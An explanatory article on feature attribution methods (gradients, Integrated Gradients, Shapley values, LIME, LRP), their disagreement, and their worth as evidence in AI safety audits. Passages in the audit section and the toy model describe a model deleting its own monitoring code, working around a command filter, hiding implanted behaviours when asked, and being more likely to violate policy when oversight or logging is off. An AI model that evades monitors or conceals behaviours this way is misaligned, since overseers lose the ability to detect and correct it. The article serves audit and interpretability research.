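# Feature attribution disagreement and the use of saliency methods in AI safety audits

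## Background: attribution scores, safety audits and what counts as evidence

Feature attribution methods, also known as saliency methods, score each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much that part mattered to one output. These parts, called features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt or the columns of a table. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. In the scores for that prediction, sneezing and headache count towards it, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

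Such scores appeal to people who check models because they can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied their method to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words that drove one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. However, different attribution methods often give conflicting scores for the same output, and it is unclear how much this weakens the scores as evidence in a safety audit.

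### Models, logits and activations

Attribution methods treat a model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number. Most models have many outputs, so the analyst has to pick one. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a raw score called a logit for every token that might come next. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Analysts often explain the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made the same choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to maximise a class score, because the probability of a class can rise just from a fall in the scores of other classes.

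A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers that a component of the network produces on a given input are its activations. Individual activations rarely mean anything to a human reader, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express them as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and people can often label it. An analyst can compute attributions for latents in much the same way as for words or pixels.

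The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, so the gradient takes very little compute.

### The main attribution methods

The oldest of the methods described here uses the gradient as it stands:

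score of feature i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from linear models, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. Because they took absolute values, their maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but not whether increasing the pixel's value raises or lowers the output.

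Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the feature's value:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows why the multiplication matters with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher, at 10 against 1.05. But if someone has put 100 units into the first and 1 unit into the second, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 105 and 10, which reverses the order. The gradient is more useful for deciding where to invest one more unit, and the product for explaining where the money came from. The paper calls the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, and the product a global one because it describes a feature's effect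 relative to a reference point.

That reference point is the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. Analysts commonly use a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built their method, Integrated Gradients, around it. They began from a defect of plain gradients. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is the only thing that raised the output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

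score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line approximate the integral.

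Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Other researchers then found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports these counterexamples and proves four repaired versions, one of which keeps the original symmetry requirement and adds another about rescaling the inputs. Each version proves uniqueness only within a stated class of methods, and it favors Integrated Gradients only for someone who accepts its axioms.

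Occlusion does without derivatives. The analyst replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

Perturbation methods intervene on the input by removing features and measuring how the output changes. They need a new model run for each feature, and Ancona and colleagues note that this can take hours for a single image. The result also depends on how much the analyst removes at once. In their example, covering the same picture with grey patches of different sizes produced different maps, and only the maps made with larger patches highlighted the main subject.

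Occlusion tests each feature with all the others in place. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, test it in every possible company. Let N be the set of all n features, S any subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present. Then

score of feature i = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

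The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i when the features arrive in random order. The second is what i adds when it joins S. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought these values into wide use under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, within a broad class of additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

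The proof takes v as given, but v is hard to define because most models cannot run with a feature missing. Analysts therefore have to choose how to represent absent features. Lundberg and Lee average the output over inputs that share the features in S. A simpler convention sets absent features to their baseline values. Exact computation is also difficult because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, so analysts generally have to sample subsets when there are more than about twenty features.

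LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For a text, it deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each mutilated copy and fits a linear function g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i survived and 0 if it did not. The fit minimises

Σ over copies z of π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

with a cap on the number of words that may have a nonzero weight. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives copies less influence the greater their distance D from the original, and σ sets how fast that influence fades. The weights wᵢ are the attribution scores. Lundberg and Lee found a particular choice of π that makes the same regression, without the cap, return Shapley values. LIME's own choice does not.

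Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, assign the output unit a relevance equal to f(x) and hand it down layer by layer, so that the total stays the same at each step. In their basic rule a unit i with activation aᵢ, joined by weights wᵢₖ to units k in the layer above, receives

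Rᵢ = Σₖ ( aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ ) × Rₖ

If unit i supplied 30% of the weighted input to unit k, it receives 30% of k's relevance. The fraction needs an adjustment when its denominator is close to zero. Ancona and his co-authors proved that a common version of the method with such an adjustment gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU.

LRP is a family of methods, because Bach and his co-authors defined it as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need extra rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies two operations that the original rules did not cover: multiplying attention weights by the vectors they weight, and normalising activations. Early versions of LRP for transformers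 used its rules only inside the attention blocks. Two analysts who both report "LRP scores" may therefore have used different calculations.

Every method above similarly depends on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method avoids them, and that a score has meaning only together with the baseline, path, definition of an absent feature or propagation rule behind it.

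### Audits, investigations and evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether the developer's specific safety and security claims are true, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The work calls for outsiders partly for their expertise and partly because a company that wants to release a product has reasons to find it safe. The access that Brundage and colleagues call for includes model internals, which an auditor needs to use gradients, Integrated Gradients or LRP, while occlusion, Shapley values and LIME require only the ability to run the model.

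Alignment auditing is narrower. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes it as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. A misalignment investigation is narrower still and usually begins with an incident, such as a company catching its model deleting the code that monitors it. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls such an act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent but acted anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The remedy depends on which it was. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a model that was only trying to reduce delay, but a model intent on subversion would work around it.

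An auditor can ask a model about hidden behaviours, but the answer comes from the system under suspicion. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with implanted behaviours that the models do not disclose when asked directly. A denial can still be evidence. A result is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures its strength. Suppose that a model without a hidden loyalty denies having one 99% of the time, and that a model with a hidden loyalty denies it 95% of the time. A denial then favours the model having no hidden loyalty by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which is very weak evidence. Likewise, a high attribution score for a feature supports the claim that the model relied on it only to the extent that the score would have been less likely without that reliance.

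### Four claims an auditor might make

The test can be more or less demanding, depending on what the auditor wants to establish. A dependence claim holds that the output depended on feature A. To make the claim precise, the auditor has to specify what A would have been instead and what would happen to the other features. For example, the auditor might claim that the score would have been lower if the prompt had left out one sentence and kept the rest.

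An independence claim is a claim that the output did not depend on feature A. Developers have strong reasons to make such claims, for instance that a screening model does not use nationality. The claim covers a range of alternative values of A, so testing one of them can refute the claim if the output changes, but cannot confirm it if the output stays the same, because the other values remain untested.

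A ranking claim, that feature A mattered more than feature B, also requires a common scale for the two features. As the investment example shows, changing the scale can reverse the order. All three are reliance claims, meaning claims about whether and how an output depended on named features of the input.

A motive claim goes further and gives the model's reason for acting, such as to avoid detection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. No single output can show such a factor. The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, and argues more generally that many motives fit the same behaviour. If a sentence about weak oversight made a violation more likely, the model may have been exploiting the gap or reading the sentence as permission.

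### A toy model

In a large network nobody knows the correct answer to most of these questions in advance. A model small enough to work through by hand does not have that problem. Take an AI agent whose output f is its score for the option "violates the policy", computed from three features of its situation:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃

Here x₁ is "oversight low", x₂ is "logging off" and x₃ is "request urgent". A value of 1 means the feature is present and 0 means it is absent. The formula also accepts values in between, which gradient-based methods require. The input to explain is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0). The output is 1.3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so a method that satisfies completeness gives the three features scores that sum to 1.3.

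Urgency adds 0.3 regardless of the other two features. Low oversight and missing logs overlap, because either one alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1 and adding the other has no effect. At the input to be explained, x₁ + x₂ equals 2, well above the value of 1 at which the term stops increasing.

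## What it means for attributions to disagree, and how often they do

In that flat region, the gradient for x₁ and x₂ is zero, and removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1.3. Plain gradients, gradient times input and occlusion therefore score the three features 0, 0 and 0.3, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. An auditor who used occlusion would report that urgency was the only feature that mattered, but would report that it mattered least if they used Shapley values.

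Two attributions can have different scores without disagreeing. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because a LIME score is a regression weight and a SHAP score is a share of the output. They counted explanations as disagreeing if they had different top features (21 of the 25), opposite signs (19), a different order among the top features (18), or a reversed order for two features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

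Twenty-one of the 25 participants (84%) had often run into some form of disagreement. They were probably better placed than most to notice it, because the researchers recruited them through explainability groups and mailing lists, and 22 of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign when picking the k:

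feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (features in both lists at the same position) / k

sign agreement = (features in both lists with the same sign) / k

signed rank agreement = (features in both lists at the same position and with the same sign) / k

The other two apply to any set of n features that the analyst chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's positions in the two rankings:

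rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

pairwise rank agreement = (pairs of features in the same order in both rankings) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose that two methods score five features of an AI agent's situation as follows.

| Feature | Method A | Position | Method B | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight low | +0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Logging off | +0.4 | 2 | +0.3 | 3 |
| Request urgent | +0.3 | 3 | +0.2 | 4 |
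| Tools available | +0.2 | 4 | +0.4 | 2 |
| User senior | +0.1 | 5 | +0.1 | 5 |

With k = 3, both lists contain "oversight low" and "logging off", so feature agreement is 2/3. Only "oversight low" has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only "logging off" has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Over all five features, the squared differences in position add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Eight of the ten pairs stay in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.8. This last figure alone doesn't show that the methods disagree about the direction in which low oversight pushed the output.

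Chance also affects the measures differently. Two unrelated rankings of n features have an average rank correlation of 0, but an average pairwise agreement of 0.5 and an average feature agreement of k/n. If k is 5 and n is 7, two top-five lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Rank agreement can be too harsh. If one method puts the other's top feature at the bottom of the list and every other feature one place higher, the score is 0, although both lists hold the same features. Krishna and colleagues tried a version that gives partial credit for near misses, and it showed more agreement.

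### Disagreement, instability and unfaithfulness

All six measures compare two methods on the same model, input and output. A single method is unstable if its scores shift when the input changes slightly but the prediction stays the same, and unfaithful if its scores don't match what the model does. A method that always gave its top score to the first word of a prompt would be perfectly stable, and two such methods would agree completely, but their scores would carry no information about the model. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from psychometrics for this distinction. A reliable measurement gives the same answer when repeated, and a valid one measures what it should.

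Attributions can also differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one method, SHAP, to different models that make the same prediction. Across 20 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. In census data, sex can be among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that makes the same prediction, so a fairness audit would flag only the logistic regression. Both explanations may be accurate, because two models can reach the same answer from different features.

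### Agreement in tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four datasets and six kinds of model. The methods were LIME, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input).

Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has 7 features of criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features of loan applicants. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on every measure, and so did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Agreement across the two pairs was consistently poor, which matches the distinction Ancona and colleagues drew between local and global attributions. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. Agreement was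 lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and lower or about the same for neural networks as for logistic regression. In a further test on tables with up to 128 features, agreement did not change drastically as the number of features grew, except that LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest table.

The text model sorted news items by topic. It was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. With k set to 11, a quarter of the average length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so they rarely put the same word in the same position. Random rankings would score about 0.02. The methods agreed more on the overall order, with rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

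The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each photograph and agreed closely, with feature agreement of 0.95, rank correlation of 0.90 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. Gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units affects agreement, but their comparison cannot isolate that effect because the methods differed too.

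The type of network can matter as much as the choice of methods. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attributions for 500 examples from each of five language datasets using Kendall's τ, which rescales pairwise rank agreement to run from −1 to 1 (τ = 2 × pairwise agreement − 1). The average τ between methods was 0.43 for a bidirectional LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. This means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 71% of the time for the LSTM and 55% of the time for the transformer, where chance would give 50%. On sentences from film reviews, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was 0.87 with the LSTM but only 0.05 with DistilBERT.

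These figures are based on rankings of every word, including those that hardly matter. Neely and colleagues point out that a handful of strongly positive or negative words usually decides the sentiment of a review, and that human annotators might not know how to rank the rest. A low τ can therefore come partly from differences in how methods rank unimportant words. In an extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) got similar results with two other correlation coefficients, and they advise against evaluating methods by their agreement at all.

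Top-k comparisons avoid the problem of unimportant words. *PLEX* (2025) introduces an attribution method for text classifiers built on large language models and compares it with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods picked the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top-two lists overlapped by only 55% and their top-three lists by about 50%. The overlap rose again for longer lists, which *PLEX* treats as a growing consensus. Some of that rise is guaranteed, because the overlap always reaches 100% when k equals the number of words.

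In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that the two methods that agreed most on one news dataset were DeepLIFT and attention weights, which set how much a transformer draws on each word. Even so, they ranked a quarter of all word pairs in opposite orders. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME rank credit-risk features across a whole dataset rather than for a single loan. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, and 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight were in the same order. However, LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns against averaging such rankings because the result would not be a consensus.

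Recent work on images also shows less agreement than the figures for LIME and KernelSHAP would suggest. Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared LIME with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer of a network. On Pascal VOC, the source of Krishna and colleagues' photographs, the area that both methods highlighted was often less than 0.4 of the area that at least one highlighted. If the two regions were the same size, a ratio of 0.4 would mean that each shared about 57% of its pixels with the other.

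### Stability under small changes

A stability test should compare only images that get the same prediction, because an explanation ought to change when the prediction does. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images, and compared attributions before and after only where the model's top class stayed the same. They report rank correlations on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation. Converted to the usual scale, where 0 means no correlation, their ImageNet results are 0.93 for Grad-CAM, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, 0.16 for LIME and 0.14 for GradientSHAP, a sampling-based relative of Integrated Gradients. Roughly half of the 100 highest-scoring values in each map stayed in the top 100 with Grad-CAM, compared with about a tenth with Integrated Gradients.

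Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its low resolution. The suite compares maps pixel by pixel and does not rotate the second map back, so a method that followed an object to its new position would lose points. For most of the models, Grad-CAM starts from a 7 × 7 grid, which blurs such movements. The number of pairs that passed the filter is also unclear. One published breakdown gives an average of 63% for ImageNet, while the ranges in another imply that no dataset could average more than about 41%. On the other two datasets, fewer than 1% of pairs passed the filter after shifting, brightening or compression. The finding that geometric changes disturb attributions more than changes in brightness or noise therefore rests mostly on rotation and noise.

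A paraphrase is the natural small change to make to text. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) measured the stability of SHAP explanations for three BERT-family models on two sets of film reviews. Paraphrasing lowered the stability score in every case, by 9% to 23%. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports better figures for its own method on models that generate text word by word. After a paraphrase, the top five features overlapped by 86% on average, and the rank correlation was 0.69.

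Other researchers keep the input fixed and change the model slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of DistilBERT with small random changes to the weights and ranked words by the attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring words, 88% were unstable, meaning they swapped order more than 10% of the time, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped half the time. When the copies came from ordinary fine-tuning instead, only 14.5% of pairs were unstable, so little can be inferred about normal retraining from the 88% figure.

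Retraining changed attributions more in speech models. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one speech model nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the top 20% of input features overlapped. The models were at least 99% accurate, yet in most conditions the overlap stayed below 0.6. When LIME was applied to very short slices of sound, the overlap was barely higher than for shuffled scores. Overlap was much higher when the researchers removed whole words in a task that depended on recognising spoken commands, but not when the task was to identify the speaker or the speaker's gender. The researchers assume that the nine models rely on the same features. If the models instead learned different cues from the same voices, some of the low overlap reflects real differences between them.

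### How practitioners choose between conflicting attributions

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. Each saw five pairs of attributions for predictions by the COMPAS network, and in 68% of responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers selected the examples, so this figure does not estimate how often methods conflict. The paper describes the selection both as a range of levels of agreement and as the cases where each pair of methods agreed best.

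When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation intuitively looked more plausible. Intuition is a poor way to settle disagreements in an audit for hidden behaviour, because auditors tend to choose the explanation they already expected.

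The study is best known for finding that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no way to decide. That figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no method for resolving the disagreements, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

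## Why methods disagree: different questions and real errors

Every score for the toy model, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃, can be checked by hand. At the input (1,1,1), changing only low oversight (x₁) or only missing logs (x₂) leaves the output the same, so gradients and occlusion give a nonzero score only to urgency (x₃).

Integrated Gradients moves all three features together from the baseline (0,0,0). The first term stops rising at the halfway point, where x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. The gradient for x₁ is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages 0.5. For Shapley values, whichever of x₁ and x₂ is added first raises the term by 1, and the other leaves it unchanged. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

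| Method | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0, 0.3 | How fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.3 | How far the output falls if one feature goes and the others stay |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | Each feature's share of the rise in output as all features move together from the baseline to the input |
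| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | What each feature adds on average when features arrive one by one in random order |

All four rows are correct. Occlusion suits an auditor who wants to know whether better oversight alone would have lowered the score (it would not have). Integrated Gradients or Shapley values suit an auditor who wants to divide the whole rise from 0 to 1.3 among the features. The two auditors contradict each other only if both write that their top feature "mattered most" without saying in what sense.

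Researchers often don't define what an explanation should achieve. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that only 11% contained any formal definition of this goal. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who named 16 attribution techniques between them.

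### Five choices that fix a score

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution, the conservation rule and the value function. Changing any of the first four can change the toy model's scores, even when the model and input stay the same.

Suppose the auditor uses (1,0,0) as the reference, or baseline input, where oversight is already low but the logs are on and nothing is urgent. The output there is already 1, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values now give 0, 0 and 0.3, the same as occlusion. A reference can also hide a feature, since covering black pixels with a black patch changes nothing. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, warns that a region whose values already match a constant baseline can get a low score even when it is important.

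The path is the route from the reference to the input. Integrated Gradients takes a straight line. A path that raised low oversight all the way to 1 before changing missing logs would give low oversight a score of 1 and missing logs a score of 0. Shapley values average the scores over all routes that change one feature at a time in this way. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that, with a single reference, Shapley values use only the model's outputs at inputs where each feature is fully present or fully absent, whereas Integrated Gradients uses the gradients in between. The two methods coincide at (1,1,1) because x₁ and x₂ play identical roles there. If logging were only half off (x₂ = 0.5), Shapley values would give the two features 0.75 and 0.25, and Integrated Gradients would give them 0.67 and 0.33.

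The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input a method uses and how much weight each copy gets. In LIME, the width σ controls these weights. For the toy model, LIME's regression has an exact solution if it uses all eight possible copies, has no cap on the number of features and takes D² to be the number of features removed:

score of x₁ = score of x₂ = q / (1 + q), where q = exp(−1/σ²)

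Urgency scores 0.3 at every width σ. The other two features each score 0.27 at σ = 1 and 0.44 at σ = 2, so widening σ moves urgency from first place to last.

Methods such as LRP pass relevance back through a network according to a conservation rule. For non-negative inputs, the toy model's first term equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (1,1,1), the first unit contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes −1. The first unit passes relevance of 1 to each of x₁ and x₂. The second unit has a constant term, or bias, of −1. If the rule treats the bias as a contributor, x₁ and x₂ each receive −1 from this unit and end up with 0. If the rule divides relevance only among the inputs, each receives −0.5 and ends up with 0.5. LRP can therefore reproduce either row of answers depending on how it treats the bias, which few audit reports would mention.

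### What it means for a feature to be absent

The value function is the v(S) in the Shapley formula. In the toy model an absent feature is simply 0. With real data, analysts often average over the values that the feature takes in other cases, and they can do this in two ways:

interventional: v(S) = average of f when the features in S keep their values and the rest come from the data regardless of S

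conditional: v(S) = average of f over cases in the data that share the values of the features in S

The two agree when the features are independent of each other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example where they differ. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂ altogether. At the input (1,1):

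| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the conditional column, x₂ gets half the credit although it doesn't appear in the formula, because x₂ = 1 guarantees that x₁ = 1. The model is linear, so the conflict doesn't depend on interactions between features, as *GRANITE* (2026) also notes. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness proof for Shapley values means little in practice, because the different versions give very different results.

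Janzing and his co-authors argue for the interventional version. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so the right comparison sets an input to a value and leaves the others alone. This comparison, however, uses inputs such as (1,0), which never occur in the data. The formula f = x₁ still works on them, but a trained network may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. In a second experiment, they simulated a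 drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit across correlated genes that the model had dropped as redundant.

Claims about whether a model relies on a feature are about the model, so the interventional version is the right one for testing them. Suppose a developer says that its screening model does not use nationality. A conditional score for nationality could be high because nationality correlates with something the model does use, so a high score would not disprove the claim. It might still point to a proxy for nationality. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on data from 25,535 people without including body mass index, which still received credit under the conditional version because it correlates with features such as waist size. They acknowledge that an ordinary check of correlations can also find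 proxies.

### Attributions as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more unified account. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing: they replace the model f near an input x₀ with a linear function g, chosen to minimise

average over ξ drawn from Z of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

Here ξ is a random change to the input, the neighbourhood Z determines which changes count, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ.

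| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise added to every feature | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Larger noise added to every feature | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME | Noise added to every feature | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | All features scaled down together, very slightly | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | All features scaled by one factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
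| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed, near copies weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The toy model illustrates why no single choice is best. Near (1,1,1), the linear function 1 + 0.3·x₃ matches the output exactly, but at (0,0,0) it gives 1 where the true output is 0. The function 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.3·x₃ is right at both of those points. However, it predicts that removing low oversight alone would cut the output by 0.5, when in fact nothing would change. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a simple function fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least

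d(f, G) = min over g in G of the largest error of g on any input

where G is the set of allowed simple functions. If f is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Even on a linear model, the methods can give different numbers. Those that add noise return the weights w, while the others return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. Krishna and colleagues found two clusters of methods that match this difference in units, and Han and her co-authors found the same clusters when they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy. In their test of how well the methods find unimportant features, the noise-adding methods did better when the test added noise, and the others did better when it set features to zero.

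The account does not fit Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the authors say the equivalence holds mostly by definition. The account also describes what each method computes when it works properly, so it cannot explain away errors in a particular calculation.

### How much of the conflict comes from baselines

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) tested neural networks on simulated data where they knew each feature's effect. One feature adds its own value to the outcome and averages 2. Its typical score is 2 if the baseline is zero, but 0 if the baseline is the feature's average. The ranking of features for a single case can therefore change completely with the baseline, without either ranking being wrong.

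In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks for each setting, with 12 features. For each feature, they correlated the attribution scores with the true effects across 1,000 test cases. This correlation ignores any constant shift or rescaling, so it largely filters out differences due to baselines. With standard preprocessing, most methods then tracked the true effects and so agreed with each other. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement.

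That conclusion is too broad, because their data had no correlated features or interactions, and either can cause disagreement. In the toy model, occlusion and Shapley values conflict even though they use the same baseline, because low oversight and missing logs overlap.

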